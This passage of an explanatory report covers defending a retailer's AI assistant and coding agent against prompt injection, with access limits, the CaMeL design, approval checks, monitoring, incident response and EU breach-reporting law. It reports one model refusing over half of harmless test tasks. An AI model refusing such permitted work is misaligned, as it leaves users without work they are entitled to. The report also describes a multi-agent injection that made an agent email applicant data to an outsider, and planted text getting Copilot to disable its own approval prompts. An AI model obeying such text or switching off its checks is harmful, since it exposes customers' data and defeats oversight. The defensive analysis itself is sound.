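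This limit accounts for the 97% cut in the expected theft loss. But it means that customers with unusual requests, such as a man asking about his mother's order, will have to wait for a member of staff. The limit doesn't stop an injected instruction from stealing the data of the customer being served. It also doesn't help when users can open material that the assistant is supposed to leave alone, as with the confidential emails that Copilot summarised.

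For the coding agent, the developer's access is too wide. The agent should have a separate account that can write to only one project and use only a test database. These limits fail if a more powerful key is in a file that the agent can read, as it was at PocketOS.

### Separating outside text from private data

Meta's Rule of Two forbids an unsupervised agent from combining outside text, private data and the power to act. The agent can switch from one pair of these to another during a session, but only if it can't switch back. The retailer's coding agent could start with web access but no private code or keys. After it has read the public documentation, the software would cut off its outside connections for the rest of the session and then give it access to the private code. A planted instruction might still be in the context, but the agent would have no way to send the code out. It could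 still write something harmful into the project, so a person would have to approve its changes.

Meta gives no figures for how many tasks an agent can still complete under the rule. How much the rule limits an agent depends on the job. For example, an agent that needs to check the web again halfway through its work would have to start a new session.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, can keep all three properties in one session by dividing the work between two models. A planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. For a refund, the program might extract the order number from an email, look up the order and draft a reply to the address on the account. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number. Because the planning model never sees the email, hidden text can't add a step to the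 program. At worst, it makes the second model return the wrong order number. The software that runs the program also records where each value came from, so before each tool call it can apply rules such as "never send customer records to an address found in an email".

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested the design on systems in which one agent passes work to several others. The table shows how many of 97 harmless office tasks the agents completed and how many of 949 attempts to inject instructions succeeded.

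| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

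Fable 5's scores are low because it refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the 45 tasks left after excluding those refusals, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend towards smaller losses in stronger models, because they can plan better without seeing the data. The trend is uneven, though. On a second set of 112 tasks, about maintaining industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost only 5 percentage points, but Fable 5 lost 21, more than the much older GPT-4.1 did.

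The few attacks that succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, where every agent was running CaMeL, a user asked for a colleague to be sent a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' data, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a third agent. That agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's words, so its planning model read the instruction and also emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. No attack succeeded after that, but GPT-5.5's score on the office tasks fell further, to 66.0%.

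The tests of CaMeL used no rules about where data may go, so the results don't measure protection against an attacker who corrupts a value inside a permitted plan. Anyone who uses the design must also write those rules and describe the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model has to write its program before any tool returns a result.

CaMeL suits some jobs better than others because it assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. The customer-service assistant's users are strangers, so the retailer would have to write its own instructions for each common type of request and treat the customer's words as data. That could work for refunds, but a customer with an unusual problem would need a member of staff. A coding agent has a different difficulty, because the bug report that explains what it has to fix may come from an outsider.

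### Approval and automatic checks

The retailer can require a person to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as paying money, deleting records or emailing a customer list. Suppose the assistant proposes 3,000 refunds a month and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take 100 hours. If only 600 are above $100 and the retailer checks just those, it would take 20 hours. An attacker could then ask for $99 at a time, so the payment software should also cap each customer's total refunds per month.

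People who approve actions miss problems, and may miss more when problems are rare. Meta warns that users may confirm a warning blindly. For payments, the approval screen should take the amount and recipient directly from the payment software, because a manipulated model could write a misleading summary. For deletions, a waiting period is often better than approval. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, lets the owner undo a deletion that nobody questioned at the time.

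Automatic checks are cheaper than people, but each covers a narrow range of failures.

| Check | What it prevents | What it costs | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up web addresses in generated code | Code that contacts a known scam site | A short wait and some false alarms | Scam sites that nobody has reported |
| Allowing only approved versions of packages | Installing a package whose name the agent invented | Developers wait for approval of new packages | Malicious code that was in the package when the firm approved it |
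| Scanning commits for passwords and keys | Live credentials entering the project's history | False alarms from dummy keys | Credentials already in the agent's context or sent elsewhere |
| Deleting conversations after a short period | Thieves finding years of old conversations | Less evidence for investigations | Thieves copying data as it arrives |

The agent must not be able to change the settings of these checks, since planted text once led Copilot to turn off its own approval prompts. The checks should run on a separate system after the agent submits its work.

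Short retention can also destroy evidence a firm needs after a leak. Microsoft was still contacting users affected by the Copilot fault four weeks after the date it gave for the problem. A customer that deleted its logs after 14 days would by then have lost the first two weeks. The retailer could delete the text of conversations after 60 days but keep a smaller log for a year, listing which records the assistant opened, which tools it called and where it sent anything, without the contents.

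### Built-in limits or a well-trained model

The large advantage of relying on a model that its provider has trained to resist injection is that the system can still do all its work. On the office tasks, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL reduced task completion by 13.4 percentage points with no measured gain in security. If the retailer's assistant had the same drop, staff would handle 6,700 more conversations a month, at a cost of about $160,000 a year. The smaller drop on the maintenance tasks, 5.4 points, would cost about $65,000 a year. Either cost would exceed the $60,000 that the retailer expects to lose from theft with no limits.

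Built-in limits are useful because they don't depend on how well the attacker writes. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model in large tests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that training and defensive prompts give no formal guarantee for the same reason. A refund cap in the payment software works against attacks nobody has thought of yet, and it still works after the provider changes the model. Developers can also read the code that enforces the cap. It may contain bugs, as Microsoft's did, but developers can fix the ones they find.

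The choice depends on what each limit costs and how much loss it prevents. The one-record limit costs the retailer $40,000 a year and removes $58,000 of its expected theft loss. Adding CaMeL could save at most the remaining $2,000. The retailer should therefore put simple, fixed limits around money, customer records and deletion, and rely on a well-trained model and its safeguards for the rest. A bank whose agent can move millions of dollars might reasonably accept the lost tasks and use CaMeL as well.

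### Monitoring

After deployment, the retailer can leave some invented customers in its live database and set an alarm for any reply, email or web request that contains one. If 50 of the 500,000 customers are invented, a thief who takes 30,000 records at random has a 94% chance of missing any particular one, but only about a 5% chance (0.94^50) of missing them all. A thief could still get past the alarm by encoding the data, so each invented customer should have an email address that appears nowhere else. Any message to that address would suggest that somebody has the stolen records.

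These invented records are very unlikely to reveal a small leak, because a single record sent to the wrong person has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being one of them. The software can catch small leaks by comparing the owner of every record in the assistant's context with the customer the assistant is serving, and reporting any mismatch.

The logs should let an investigator reconstruct what the assistant read and sent in any conversation. The retailer can test this before an incident by choosing a conversation at random and asking someone who didn't build the system to list, within an hour, the records the assistant read, the tool calls it made and the recipients of anything it sent.

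The retailer should repeat the permission probes, the injection tests and the tests with a broken refund tool whenever the model changes. If the provider allows it, the retailer should stay on the old version until the new one has passed. A provider may also change something without announcing it, so the retailer should run a smaller test every week. If a change raises the failure rate from almost nothing to 3%, 100 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching it. If the rate rises only to 0.3%, the chance is 26%.

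The firm should set the threshold for switching the assistant off before anything goes wrong. One confirmed case of another customer's data leaving the firm is enough to cut off access to customer records. Some wrong answers will always occur, so their threshold should be based on their usual number. Suppose customers report an average of four a week, independently of one another. Reports would reach a threshold of ten a week by chance about once every two and a half years. If a fault tripled the average to 12, there would be a 76% chance of reaching the threshold in the first week.

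Whoever is on duty should be able to use the switch without asking permission. It should have separate settings for refunds, customer records and the whole assistant, so that a problem with one function doesn't force the retailer to turn everything off. The retailer also needs enough staff on call to take over the assistant's conversations, or managers will hesitate to use the switch.

### The first hours of an incident

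Suppose a customer reports that the assistant has emailed her another customer's order history. The person on duty should immediately cancel the keys that give the assistant access to customer records and outgoing email, because adding an instruction to the system prompt isn't enough.

Next, the retailer should suspend automatic deletion and copy the logs to a place where the assistant's account can't change them. It should ask the provider and other suppliers to keep their logs too. If developers restart the system or fix the code first, they could erase the evidence.

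The investigator then checks the conversation's context to see whether the AI system made up the order. By noon on Friday she has found the stranger's record there, so the leak is real.

Only one person has complained, but others may have been affected, so the retailer now has to check. Suppose the fault lies in a database query that a developer changed on Tuesday. The investigator searches all the conversations since then and finds 42 in which the context contained another customer's record, including nine in which the assistant revealed it. Those nine cases are the most urgent, but the other 33 records were still sent to the model's provider unnecessarily.

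### Notifying authorities and customers

If the retailer has customers in the EU, it may have to report the leak under the GDPR. Article 33 requires an organisation to notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, and to explain any longer delay. It doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. The retailer reached that point at noon on Friday, so it has until noon on Monday.

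The first report can be incomplete, because the law lets a firm supply information in phases. The firm also has to keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. A supplier that handles data for the retailer must tell the retailer about a breach "without undue delay". That phrase doesn't set a number of hours, so the retailer should specify one in the contract.

Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, says customers have a right to know if the risk to them is high. The risk can differ between people in the same leak. A list of coats is harmless to most customers, but a leaked home address can put some people in danger. The retailer could tell all nine customers, which takes little effort and avoids guessing who is in danger.

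The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises a proposal to extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and focus notification on higher-risk breaches. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but no obligation has changed yet, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027. Hickman, quoted by the law firm White & Case (2026), expects the longer deadline to make little difference to most companies, since a first report always lacks detail.

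Article 73 of the AI Act imposes a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it wouldn't normally apply to the retailer's assistant. The reports go to national authorities, as A&O Shearman explains. The European Commission originally said the duty would apply from August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The timeline lists no separate date for Article 73, so a firm with a high-risk system should get legal advice before it assumes that incident reporting has been postponed too.

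### Correcting the harm and speaking publicly

To correct the fault, the retailer should repair the database query, ask the nine recipients to delete what they received, and add a test that would have caught the mistake. It should run that test before it restores the assistant's access. If the assistant had instead invented a refund policy, the retailer would need to contact everyone who had read it, preferably before they bought anything. Honouring the invented policy may be cheaper than disputing it, as Air Canada's case suggests.

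The retailer should usually message affected customers before making a public statement, so that they don't learn about the leak from the news. If the leak is already public, the retailer should publish a short statement at once and add details later. It should say what information leaked, how many people were affected and what it still doesn't know. Saying "We have found no evidence of misuse" is misleading if the retailer has no logs to check.

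### How organisations have responded

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, first published in March 2026) examined how organisations and others responded to AI incidents. The study used 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article for each. A language model extracted the responses from the articles and sorted 6,893 of the entries into 32 types of response, with up to five types per entry. The table gives the lowest and highest share of entries across the three databases.

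| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
| --- | --- |
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34% to 45% |
| Investigating the incident | 30% to 43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20% to 25% |
| Compensation or limits on sales | 13% to 16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3% to 4% |

The last row almost certainly understates how often organisations deny or delay, because few articles report a company's silence. Popchanovska and colleagues also meant to count a company's legal defence as part of the court case, not as denial. Some entries are also sorted wrongly. For example, one counts as denial because an executive answered a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you."

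A company can fix problems while denying that it broke the law. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data after a breach exposed conversations and payment information. OpenAI blocked access in Italy and fixed several of the problems before restoring access, but maintained that it already complied with the law.

Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm because it keeps information from regulators and others who could force a correction. That is plausible, but they can't test it with their data, because the articles report what companies announced, which may differ from what the companies did. For example, the news site CNET told staff it would stop using AI to write articles, but a month later it was reportedly preparing to start again.

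The study also doesn't track what happened after each response, so it can't show which responses work. Even if it did, a simple comparison could mislead, because companies probably withdraw their systems after the worst incidents. Withdrawal might then appear to cause more lawsuits and lost customers than doing nothing. A fair comparison would need incidents of similar severity and a record of how long the harm lasted and whether it recurred. The retailer has better reasons to act quickly than what other companies usually do. The law gives it 72 hours, and a faulty assistant keeps giving customers the same wrong answer until somebody stops it.
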